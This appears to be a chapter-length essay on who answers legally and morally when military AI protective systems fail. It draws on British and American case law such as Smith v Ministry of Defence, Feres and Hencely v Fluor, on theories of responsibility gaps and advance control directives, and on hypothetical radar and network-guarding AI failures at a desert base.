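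The distinction will be hard to apply to AI, since nobody can say exactly what a neural network ought to be able to detect. But the choice of definition can determine whether the standard requires any safety analysis. If an assessor decides that deaths from enemy action don't count and finds no other way for the software to hurt anyone, the index of the AI guarding the radar's computer changes from 1 to 5, and the standard requires no analysis at 5.

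## What soldiers' families can claim in court

When a protective system fails and a soldier dies, the family may want compensation and an explanation, and suing is one of the few ways to press an army for either. British families can sometimes sue the government. American families almost never can, but they may be able to sue the company that supplied the equipment.

### Two British tanks and two Land Rovers

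The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013). Part of the case arose from an incident on 25 March 2003, two days after a Patriot battery shot down the RAF Tornado. During the offensive to take Basra, several British Challenger II tanks were sitting low behind a dam so the enemy couldn't easily see them. Just before 1 a.m., the commander of another British tank, across a canal, saw two hot spots through his thermal sight and thought they might be people using a bunker. He described the location incorrectly to a sergeant, who therefore couldn't find the hot spots. After the commander saw four more, the sergeant gave him permission to fire.

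The hot spots were men on top of one of the tanks at the dam. The commander didn't know that their unit was there, and was too disoriented to realise he was firing back across the canal. His second shell killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Two other soldiers suffered serious injuries.

Allbutt's widow and the two injured men sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence, but did not accuse the man who fired. They argued that the tanks should have had devices that automatically identify a vehicle as friend or foe (IFF), and equipment that shows a crew where it is and which way it is looking. The missing equipment was protective. They also complained of poor training in recognising vehicles.

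Other families sued over Snatch Land Rovers, whose light armour gave little or no protection against roadside bombs. Private Phillip Hewett died in July 2005 in one that had none of the electronic countermeasures the Army used against such bombs. Private Lee Ellis died in February 2006 in one that had them but lacked a new component, which the camp's other Land Rovers received within days. Both families relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require a state to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life. Ellis's daughter also claimed negligence.

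### Combat immunity

The ministry wanted the court to dismiss the claims without a trial. Its main argument against the negligence claims was combat immunity, the rule that armed forces owe nobody a duty of care during active operations against an enemy. The rule comes from a 1940 Australian case about a warship that collided with a civilian ship. One judge thought it unimaginable that a court would decide whether a soldier on the battlefield could have been more careful. The navy still lost at trial because of the captain's navigation. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal applied the rule to a claim by a soldier whose own gun crew had injured him while firing into Iraq.

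Nobody in *Smith* disputed that the rule protects people in the middle of a battle, but the parties disagreed about whether it also protects those who had decided, perhaps years earlier, what equipment the soldiers would have. The judges let the tank claims go ahead by four votes to three. Lord Hope, writing for the majority, said that when people train soldiers or fit equipment to tanks, "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment".

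Hope thought that courts should also stay away from some earlier decisions, those that senior people make on political grounds, such as how to divide the defence budget. That leaves a middle ground of decisions about training and equipment made below the political level and away from the fighting. Even there, he warned judges not to impose duties that are "unrealistic or excessively burdensome". He left the Ellis negligence claim for trial because local commanders might have made some of the decisions during operations.

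Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the middle ground would prove unworkable at trial. The tank claimants themselves alleged that a major in command of the firing tank had learned about the other tanks some 12 hours earlier and had told nobody. The ministry could argue that the major, not the missing equipment, was the real cause of the deaths. The court would then have to judge his conduct in battle after all.

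Mance also distrusted hindsight. He asked whether the British lost at Isandlwana in 1879 because they had no heliograph, because they had spread their troops too widely, or because they had too few screwdrivers to open the ammunition boxes. He feared that officials would buy equipment to guard against lawsuits, and that soldiers might go to court during a war to avoid using equipment they thought inadequate. Scorer (2013) reports in *The judicialisation of war?* that other critics shared that fear. Lord Carnwath, also dissenting, thought the tank claimants faced a dilemma because combat immunity more clearly covered decisions closer to the battle, while decisions further from it looked more like policy.

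Mance was right that the facts are hard to separate, but courts face a similar difficulty when they separate a surgeon's mistake from a fault in his equipment, and they still hear those cases. If the major's silence would have led to the deaths even with the best equipment, the claimants would lose. The concern about defensive decisions is harder to dismiss, since nobody can easily count the purchases officials made or avoided for fear of being sued.

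Even Mance would have allowed some claims, such as one over an accident caused by defective equipment that could equally have happened on Salisbury Plain, an army training area in England. An AI that misses drones might have the same defect there, but nobody would die from it. Since Mance was concerned with the risks of war, he would probably have rejected a claim over a soldier killed by a drone the AI missed.

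### Apologies, settlements and a time limit

The judgment didn't establish that anyone had been careless. Hope considered it "far from clear" that the Land Rover families could prove their human rights claims, and the ministry kept contesting them. According to the BBC's *Mother wins MoD apology over 'Snatch' Land Rover death*, this changed after July 2016, when Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq War found that the ministry had known about the Land Rover's weakness and had failed for years to provide better vehicles. By then, 37 service personnel had died in Snatch Land Rovers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

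The Ministry of Defence settled with the Hewett and Ellis families and a third family. In *Defence in the Media* (August 2017), it apologised for the delay in supplying vehicles "which could have saved lives". The solicitor for Hewett's mother complained that Chilcot had received information which the ministry had told her was unavailable or too difficult to provide. A family suing over an AI would have similar trouble if the ministry withheld the software's logs and test results.

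The ministry also settled later claims over another vehicle sent to Afghanistan, the Pinzgauer. Its main defence had been combat immunity, according to Exchange Chambers' *David Knifton QC and Chris Barnes secure substantial settlements in ground-breaking claims*, an account by the claimants' barristers. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether the ministry was negligent towards the tank crews either. Settlements compensate families but give later claimants little idea of how much care the ministry owes in Hope's middle ground.

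The Law Gazette describes a December 2016 government proposal to send combat claims to a compensation scheme instead of the courts. Parliament doesn't appear to have enacted it. The Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 instead limits how late anyone can sue over operations abroad. Families normally have three years to bring a negligence claim over a death. Judges used to be able to extend this without a fixed limit, but under the Act they generally can't extend it beyond six years from the death or from when the family learned enough to sue. For human rights claims, the limit is six years from the event or, if later, one year from learning the facts. The public waited 24 years for the findings on HMS Sheffield, so counting from when a family learns the facts could matter a great deal if a software flaw contributed to a death.

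The defence secretary also has a stronger power, to revive a 1947 bar that largely prevented British service personnel and their families from suing over deaths and injuries on duty. Parliament repealed the bar in 1987 but allowed its revival for "warlike operations" abroad. No defence secretary had used this power by the time of *Smith*.

### The American bar on suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court decided that the Act does not cover injuries that arise from a service member's military duties. One of the cases before the Court concerned a soldier who had died in a barracks fire in New York State. His widow argued that the Army knew, or should have known, that the barracks were unsafe, according to the International Crimes Database's summary of *Feres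 v. United States*.

This bar is much broader than combat immunity, since it doesn't require a battle or even a war. It also applies when the negligent person was a civilian, as LSU Law explains. American courts now justify it mainly on grounds of discipline, because they don't want civilian judges to second-guess military decisions. That concern is fair if a private sues over an order, but it seems much weaker if nobody gave an order and the Army left men to sleep in a dangerous building.

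In 2023/24, Britain settled 2,663 claims by service personnel against their employer, at a cost of £135.5 million, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD common law compensation claims statistics 2023/24*. Most of these claims probably had nothing to do with combat. American service members couldn't bring most such claims, although they and their families can receive benefits without proving fault.

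### When a family can sue the contractor

*Feres* doesn't protect the companies that supply the military, so American families often sue them instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that federal law protects a supplier against a claim about a design defect under three conditions:

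1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers of those specifications.

A company is therefore protected if it built what the government wanted and was honest about the risks, but not if it sold the military a stock model or if the contract didn't mention the feature that killed someone. The judges gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide it and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

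The most important recent change is the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, worked for a subcontractor of Fluor at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. Fluor had to escort him whenever he left his work site and keep him in "constant view". In November 2016 he walked around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour, then detonated a bomb he had built there, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army's investigation put most of the responsibility on Fluor's poor supervision.

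A lower court had dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Justice Alito, dissenting, predicted that Fluor would blame the military for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, and that its lawyers might cross-examine commanders. Mance saw the same problem in the tank case. Hencely still has to prove negligence, but Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices.

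*Hencely* does not change *Feres*, and the majority noted that Congress could still pass a law protecting contractors in war zones. Under the ruling, a company that runs an AI guard cannot use a war as an excuse for failing to keep the watch it promised.

### The same death in both countries

Suppose a company's AI sorts radar tracks at a desert base and sounds an alarm when it finds a threat. To avoid false alarms from birds, it ignores anything flying slower than 60 kilometres an hour. Officials chose this limit four months before the deployment, although tests had shown that the AI would then miss some slow drones. One night the commander expects an attack on the gate and sends the only radar operator there. Half an hour later a drone flies in against the wind at 50 kilometres an hour. No alarm sounds, and the drone kills a corporal in his bed.

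| Claim against | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry or government | Could go to trial over the setting | Fails under *Feres* |
| The commander | Probably fails because of combat immunity | Almost certainly fails |
| The supplier | Possible under ordinary negligence law | Depends on who chose the setting and who knew the risk |

In Britain, the family's best claim is against the ministry, for choosing the setting at a desk with the test results available. They would have to prove that the choice was careless and that an alarm would more likely than not have saved the corporal. Carelessness isn't obvious, because a lower threshold would have meant more false alarms. The ministry would no doubt blame the commander for moving the operator, but he did so when an attack was expected, so combat immunity should protect him. *Smith* didn't involve a supplier, but the supplier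 in this case would presumably argue that the ministry chose the setting.

An American family couldn't sue the Army, because the corporal's position is very close to that of the soldier in the barracks fire. Suing the commander wouldn't help, because federal law generally makes the government the defendant when someone sues an employee over his official duties, and *Feres* would then bar the claim. A claim against the supplier would fail if the Army had approved the 60-kilometre rule after a proper warning. It could go ahead if the company had hidden the test results, if 60 kilometres was simply the factory setting, or if a programming error made the AI ignore objects at 80 kilometres as well.

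*Boyle* is harder to apply to a neural network, which may not contain any rule about speed. If the Army ordered software that detects 95% of drones and left the design to the company, the contract resembles the one for the air conditioner, and the company probably couldn't rely on *Boyle* when a family sues over how it trained the network. A company that wants the protection has a reason to get the Army's approval for the exact version it delivers and to disclose every weakness it knows about, which would also benefit the soldiers.

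Replacing a human watchkeeper with software may also help British families bring claims. If a soldier had been watching the radar that night and dismissed the drone as a bird, combat immunity would probably have defeated any claim about his mistake. The AI made the same mistake, but officials had decided how it would treat slow objects months earlier, in safety. A decision written into software beforehand may therefore fall on the side of Hope's line that courts can review. This is an inference from the majority's reasoning, and no British court appears to have ruled on the point.

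The ministry could argue that the AI classified the drone during an active operation, so combat immunity should apply to it as it would to a soldier. But a duty of care belongs to people, and the people who chose the setting weren't under attack. This argument is stronger if an air-defence headquarters changes the threshold during a raid, because an officer is then deciding during the fighting. A ministry worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore leave such settings to officers at the front, who have the least time to study the test results.

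## Proposals for who should answer: the AI, the commander, the developer or the institution

The law limits whom a dead soldier's family can sue, and the people they can sue may not be those whose decisions mattered most. Philosophers, lawyers and military writers have proposed other ways to decide who should answer when soldiers die because of an AI's mistake. A hypothetical case makes these proposals easier to compare.

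Suppose an AI agent guards the network at a desert base. At 2:10 one morning, somebody uses a laptop the agent has no record of to log in to the computer that passes the radar's warnings to the sirens. The agent estimates a 0.6 chance that this is an intruder. Its threshold for acting is 0.5, so it isolates the computer. The person is a technician who has borrowed the laptop to install an update. The agent notifies the sergeant on duty, but he has 11 other alerts to check first, and each takes about three minutes. At 2:16 a drone flies in from a direction that only this radar covers. No siren sounds, and the drone kills four soldiers in their beds. A siren at 2:14 would have given them time to reach a shelter.

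Several earlier decisions contributed to the deaths. The company that made the agent chose 0.5 as the factory setting. It tested the agent against 200 staged intrusions, and the agent caught 190, but nobody measured how often the agent isolates healthy equipment. The colonel in command of the base approved the agent after a one-hour briefing. Army headquarters had bought it so that one analyst could do the work of four.

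### Blaming the machine

The agent and the people who sent the drone were both causes of the four deaths. It's harder to say who on the defending side deserves blame, and some philosophers think that when a learning machine is involved, possibly nobody does.

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, cite his view that we can hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had a suitable alternative. A machine that keeps learning may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Its makers and users then lack the control needed to blame them fairly, and Matthias warned of the "injustice of holding men responsible for actions of machines" in such cases.

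Robert Sparrow came to a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have warned everyone that the machine would sometimes choose badly. The officer doesn't control the machine's choices, and the more independent it is, the less fair it seems to blame him for them. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

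The gap is much smaller in the radar case. Anyone could have predicted that an agent with permission to cut off a radar would sometimes cut off a healthy one, though not that it would cut off this computer at 2:10. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about civil liability, where the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the exact way it comes about need not be. On this reading, an organisation that deploys an unpredictable agent can't use the unpredictability as an excuse, because it is part of the risk.

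A real responsibility gap would require a stranger failure. The agent might, for example, learn over several years to isolate radars whenever a certain weather report arrives, even though its testing would have satisfied any reasonable expert. That could happen, but an army should examine the threshold before assuming that it has.

Most writers deny that the AI itself could bear whatever responsibility remains unassigned, since it doesn't understand what it did and has nothing to fear from punishment. The army could delete it or change its settings at every base, which might be a worthwhile repair but wouldn't punish it.

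Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders gave the best-known defence of artificial moral agents in 2004. For them, an agent is something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or harm, even if it has no feelings or consciousness. They distinguish being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. They say people can "censure" a harmful agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

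If the agent at the base learns from the logins it monitors, it probably qualifies as a moral agent. Calling it one might be useful, because investigators would then examine its behaviour whether or not they could find a guilty person. But it doesn't follow that the agent deserves blame, and Floridi and Sanders don't claim it does. Their view is compatible with blaming the colonel, the company or nobody.

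Giving the agent a role doesn't make it blameworthy either. It acted within its settings, since 0.6 is above 0.5. The fault lay in the task, because nobody had told the agent anything about what the computer was for, and a person had a duty to define the task properly.

This could change if an AI ever understood what the sirens were for and could weigh reasons for leaving them on. Walker-Munro and Assaad allow that a machine with moral agency might one day be blamed, but only alongside other parties. On that view, the colonel would still have to explain his one-hour briefing.

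### The commander who decides in advance

The colonel was asleep at 2:10, and six minutes is hardly enough to wake him and explain the problem. If he is responsible for the isolation, it must be because of a decision he made earlier. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to make that earlier decision a serious one.

Devitt models her "advance control directive" on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide. In Devitt's version, a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for people to follow. The commander would first work through simulated incidents with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a cyberattack that takes a few seconds so that the commander could consider each step. Devitt counts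 autonomous counter-cyber operations among the less controversial uses.

She lists nine things that a directive might contain. The entries for the base are invented.

| Contents of a directive | Possible entry for the base |
|---|---|
| General description of the system | Watches logins on 60 computers and can isolate any of them |
| Conditions in which it works | Reliable on the base's own network, except during software updates |
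| Authorised missions and their limits | May isolate office computers at 0.5, but the radar's computer only at 0.8 |
| Governance and legal obligations | The safety standard and network rules that apply |
| The commander's goals and attitude to risk | At night, working sirens matter more than secret files |
| Lines of responsibility | The company for detection, the colonel for thresholds, the sergeant for reconnecting |
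| Safety procedures | Post lookouts whenever the radar is cut off |
| Dealing with damaged equipment | A technician restores the computer after a wrong isolation |
| Records | Keep every alert, including those the agent dismisses |

With this directive, the agent would have left the radar connected at 0.6, and the siren would have sounded. If the colonel had signed a directive with 0.5 in it, he would have to explain why. Devitt thinks commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action, so he couldn't avoid the question by forbidding the agent to touch the radar at all. If a real intruder then silenced the sirens, the colonel would have to defend the ban.

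The directive could also clear him. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only partial information, selected to suit somebody's agenda, doesn't decide freely enough to be morally responsible. In the invented case, the company had no figures on wrong isolations to give him. That excuses him only in part, since he could have asked for the figures and refused to approve the agent without them.

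Devitt acknowledges the medical model's weak record. Much evidence suggests that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways the patient didn't anticipate, and war is hardly more predictable. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind.

That helps with the agent, but the base changes too. Suppose the colonel signs in March, when two radars cover the southern approach, and one of them leaves for repair in May. The directive still allows the agent to cut off the remaining radar because it assumes there are two. A directive therefore needs an expiry date and, more importantly, a list of changes that cancel it.

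### The person nearest the screen

In practice, an army might find it easiest to blame the sergeant. He was on duty, and a notice about the radar was on his screen for six minutes before the drone arrived.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a complicated automated system can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

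In a chapter on teams of people and AI, Devitt (2022) describes a similar category, "cooked" apples, who are good soldiers whose organisation puts them where they can't judge or act properly. She adds them to the two groups armies like to blame for wrongdoing: "bad apples", who knowingly break the rules, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge.

Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her. Uber had made the safety system less sensitive because its warnings distracted the test drivers, and a year earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. The driver was on her phone, and Devitt reports that the legal case left the driver solely liable.

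The driver was surely at fault, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Devitt points out that British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch, and that researchers have studied this loss of attention since the end of the Second World War.

The sergeant has a better defence than the driver. He was working through his alerts, and the radar's notice had 11 ahead of it, so he would have reached it after 33 minutes, at 2:43. To save anyone, he had to guess that the twelfth item was the most urgent. The army may have called him a supervisor, but he had almost no control over this isolation. He would deserve blame if he had been asleep, or if the notice had flashed "sirens off" and he had ignored it.

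Blaming him would also tempt the next sergeant to reconnect everything the moment the agent cut it off. That would keep the radar working but let real intruders back in.

A directive can turn the colonel into a crumple zone as well. If headquarters sends him 300 pages to sign on the morning the agent goes live, he takes on the responsibility without the understanding that is supposed to justify it. Devitt wants armies to look for such problems before anyone dies. She suggests that they study how operators work, asking them about their responsibility for each decision, and that they assess the strain of working with AI as a health and safety risk. Such checks at the base would soon have revealed the 33-minute queue.

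### The company that built and tested it

In a scenario from Walker-Munro and Assaad, the soldier nearest the failure has even less time. A platoon is patrolling abroad with an armed robot that communicates with one of the soldiers. Enemy hackers have broken into the robot's software, and it suddenly gives false threat warnings. The soldier opens fire and kills a member of his own platoon. The robot's false warnings, rather than its weapons, cause the death, so a protective system could fail in the same way.

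To deal with such cases, Walker-Munro and Assaad adapt the Australian law on heavy lorries. Under that law, everyone involved in a shipment must keep it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and after a crash investigators examine the whole chain to see who failed in that duty. An inquiry that treated the robot this way would look at whoever left the software open to hackers, whoever tested it, and whoever sent it abroad without considering its security. The soldier could still be liable, because Walker-Munro and Assaad think a person may be liable for not checking a machine's information by other means, although in what looks like an ambush he may have had no other way to check.

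Their scheme imposes duties from the first design onwards:

- Designers must ask whether a function is suitable for automation at all.
- Testers must cover every environment in which the army plans to use the system, and turn any safety problem they can't fix into a mandatory warning.
- The contract must state what the system is for, and the company must disclose its safety problems.
- The army must do its own testing and keep operators away from the system until they are competent.

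The company that made the agent would do badly on this list. Its test usefully showed that the agent missed about 5% of intrusions, but did not measure how often the agent isolates healthy equipment. The company could easily have measured this by running the agent on ordinary logins. The army would do no better, because it relied on the company's test.

How much the company deserves blame depends on what it knew. In a 2018 talk published by the Modern War Institute, the army lawyer Dan Maurer complained that debates about military AI focus on people who do harm knowingly or on purpose, and neglect recklessness and negligence. If the company's engineers knew that the agent often cut off healthy machines and sold it anyway, they were reckless. If they never considered the possibility, they were negligent, because they should have considered it.

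Maurer wanted to move the conversation about accountability earlier, since people can't keep up with the machines while they are operating. But he also worried about tracing responsibility too far back. When a child shoots himself with a parent's gun, it would be absurd to blame the professor who wrote the textbook that the trigger's designer studied. Responsibility might reasonably stop with people who knew, or should have known, that soldiers would rely on their work, and who could have changed it. That includes the company's test engineers, but probably not a volunteer who wrote free login software that the company copied.

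The lorry model has other weaknesses. Companies can plead the "state of the art", meaning that no reasonably practicable test could have found the defect at the time. For a neural network, that may often be true. Trade secrets and military secrecy can also keep evidence from investigators, as Walker-Munro and Assaad admit. Their requirement that a human decision-maker be able to intervene at any time is easy to meet formally, but it does not ensure that the person knows when to intervene. The sergeant could have reconnected the radar at any moment, but he did not know that he needed to.

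### The institution that chose the arrangement

Headquarters decided how many people would supervise the agent, and it was nowhere near the base that night. Filler argues in a 2026 chapter (*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*) that decisions of this kind create accountability gaps. In his view, institutions produce these gaps, not the technology, when they deliberately or through neglect let leaders substitute a machine's output for their own judgement.

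Filler writes about lethal force, but his argument applies at least as well to a radar. He relies on the same Navy rule that made USS Stark's captain answerable for his crew's failures. Part of a captain's job is to build a crew that can act responsibly without him. Similarly, headquarters can delegate the watch to an agent and a sergeant, but it remains responsible for whether they can do the job.

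He also rejects the complaint that AI is too opaque for anyone to trace responsibility. People under stress are opaque too, and an AI can record what information it used and which options it rejected. But he insists that traceability isn't accountability. Even a perfect log of the isolation, showing that the agent estimated 0.6 against a threshold of 0.5, wouldn't make anybody answer for that threshold.

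Filler uses the term "moral car wash" for leaders evading responsibility by passing a decision through so many layers of software, scores and certificates that it no longer feels like theirs. To prevent this, he would hold developers responsible for foreseeable limits in the design, operators for using the system sensibly in context, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the laws and institutions around it.

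At the base, this would place much of the responsibility on headquarters. It replaced four analysts with one, but its failure to give priority to alerts about warning systems may have been worse. Even four analysts taking the alerts in order would have reached the radar's notice only at 2:16, as the drone arrived. A rule that any alert about a warning system interrupts all other work would have let the lone sergeant finish by 2:13, in time for the siren.

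Headquarters wouldn't have avoided responsibility by refusing to buy the agent, either. Filler thinks a commander who turns down an AI that could reasonably protect friendly forces also accepts foreseeable harm. If the four analysts used to miss twice as many intruders as the agent, keeping them might have led to deaths on other nights.

The usual objection to sharing responsibility is that no one ends up taking it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. According to Devitt's chapter on human-AI teams, Nissenbaum thought computers created three further barriers to accountability: software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

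Sharing responsibility among several offices can make a system less safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that five offices could each ask how often the agent isolates healthy equipment, but each assumes another has done so and has only a 30% chance of asking. If they act independently, the chance that nobody asks is 0.7^5, or about 17%. If a single officer knew that the question was his alone and asked it 95% of the time, that chance would be only 5%.

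Filler would reply that his division gives each burden to whoever has the authority. That works for some decisions, but two of his groups could each deny responsibility for the threshold of 0.5. The company might say that the right setting depends on local conditions, which are the commander's responsibility, while the colonel might say that he thought the threshold was part of the design. The division needs to name who is responsible for each setting.

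Devitt treats armies as capable of moral responsibility, but notes the objection that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. Anyone who says the AI can't be responsible because it has no feelings seems bound to say the same of the army. The best answer is probably that an army, unlike the AI, contains people who have feelings, can understand why the deaths were wrong and can change the policy as a result. But this answer makes the army's responsibility depend on its people, so an inquiry that blames "the system" and names no one is incomplete.

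### Keeping a person in control

A different approach is to leave fewer decisions to the agent by keeping a person in control of what AI does on military networks. In 2019, states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. That principle should apply to software that can silence a base's sirens as well as to drones.

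Human control can be stricter for some actions than for others. The case for it is strongest when software strikes back at an attacker, because the attacker may be posing as a third country, and a wrong guess could start a conflict with a state that did nothing. Isolating one's own computer carries no such danger, so a person needn't approve every isolation. But a few computers at any base keep people alive. The army could require approval before the agent isolates those and let it isolate the rest on its own.

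Waiting for a person to approve isolation gives an intruder more time. Suppose the agent raises nine alerts a year about the radar's computer that are high enough to trigger isolation, and two of them are real intrusions. If the agent acts alone and the sergeant takes 33 minutes to reconnect a healthy radar, the seven false alarms leave the base without warnings for 231 minutes a year. If the agent must wait for him, the false alarms do no damage as long as he recognizes them, but the two intruders get 33 minutes each. With an analyst who is always free to answer within three minutes, they get at most three minutes each. Whether that is acceptable depends on the intruder, since one who needs only two minutes to silence the sirens could finish before the analyst answers.

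Human control therefore depends on having enough staff, and headquarters bought the agent to save staff. It also depends on what the person knows. If the sergeant had seen only "60% chance of intruder: isolate?", he might well have clicked yes. The same four soldiers would have died, and he would have been recorded as approving the isolation. To decide better than the agent, he needed to know that isolating this computer would turn off the sirens.

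### Duties that the proposals share

The proposals differ on whom to blame, but they require much of the same work beforehand, so an army can start on it without settling that philosophical question.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to an identified legal person before it acts, because current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. On a base, a named officer should be responsible for each setting that can cut off a warning system. When the colonel leaves, the agent should lose its permission to isolate the radar until his successor has read and signed the directive.

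The owner then has to set limits. Blycha and colleagues cite discussions that Australian financial regulators held with industry in 2026 about fast AI-driven cyber threats. Participants wanted firms to decide how much risk to accept, and who has authority in an emergency, before a crisis in which there is no time to ask. A limit on how long an isolation lasts would also have helped at the base. If the computer had reconnected after two minutes unless a person objected, the radar would have been working again by 2:12. A patient intruder could exploit that, so it would be better still for the agent to block the unfamiliar laptop and leave the computer connected. The limits must also be built into the software. Blycha and colleagues warn of "policy washing", in which an organisation adopts an AI policy that its systems don't apply.

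Good logs would cover the people as well as the agent. Filler wants tamper-resistant records, with every acceptance of risk and every shortcut traceable to an identifiable person. For the radar, this means recording the agent's estimate, the alerts it dismissed, the threshold, and the name of whoever left the threshold at 0.5. The records should be hard to alter because the people they implicate may be in charge of them.

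Testing has to cover both missed threats and false alarms, and testers can calculate how many trials they need. If the agent makes an error at a rate *r*, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An agent that misses 5% of intrusions has just under a 5% chance of catching all of 59 staged ones, so an agent that catches all 59 probably misses fewer than one in 20. By the same method, testers need about 3,000 harmless logins without a mistake to show that the agent wrongly isolates the radar's computer in fewer than one in 1,000. Harmless logins are easy to collect because every base produces them daily, but the test must include unusual ones, such as a technician using a borrowed laptop.

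Even at an error rate of one in 1,000, the agent will wrongly cut off the radar's computer about once every 50 days if people log in to it 20 times a day. The colonel should have that figure before he signs, so that he can arrange lookouts.

Any deaths must be followed by an inquiry, which the people who bought the agent should not run. The inquiry needs access to the company's test records and permission to trace decisions up to headquarters. It should tell the families as much as it safely can and immediately warn every other base that uses the same software.

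An army that investigates only after deaths will learn slowly, however. If the radar is wrongly offline for 231 minutes a year and attacks come at random, any one attack has less than a one in 2,000 chance of falling in that time. Nearly every wrong isolation will pass without harm, and officers may take this as proof that the agent is safe. Somebody should have the job of investigating the harmless cases too.
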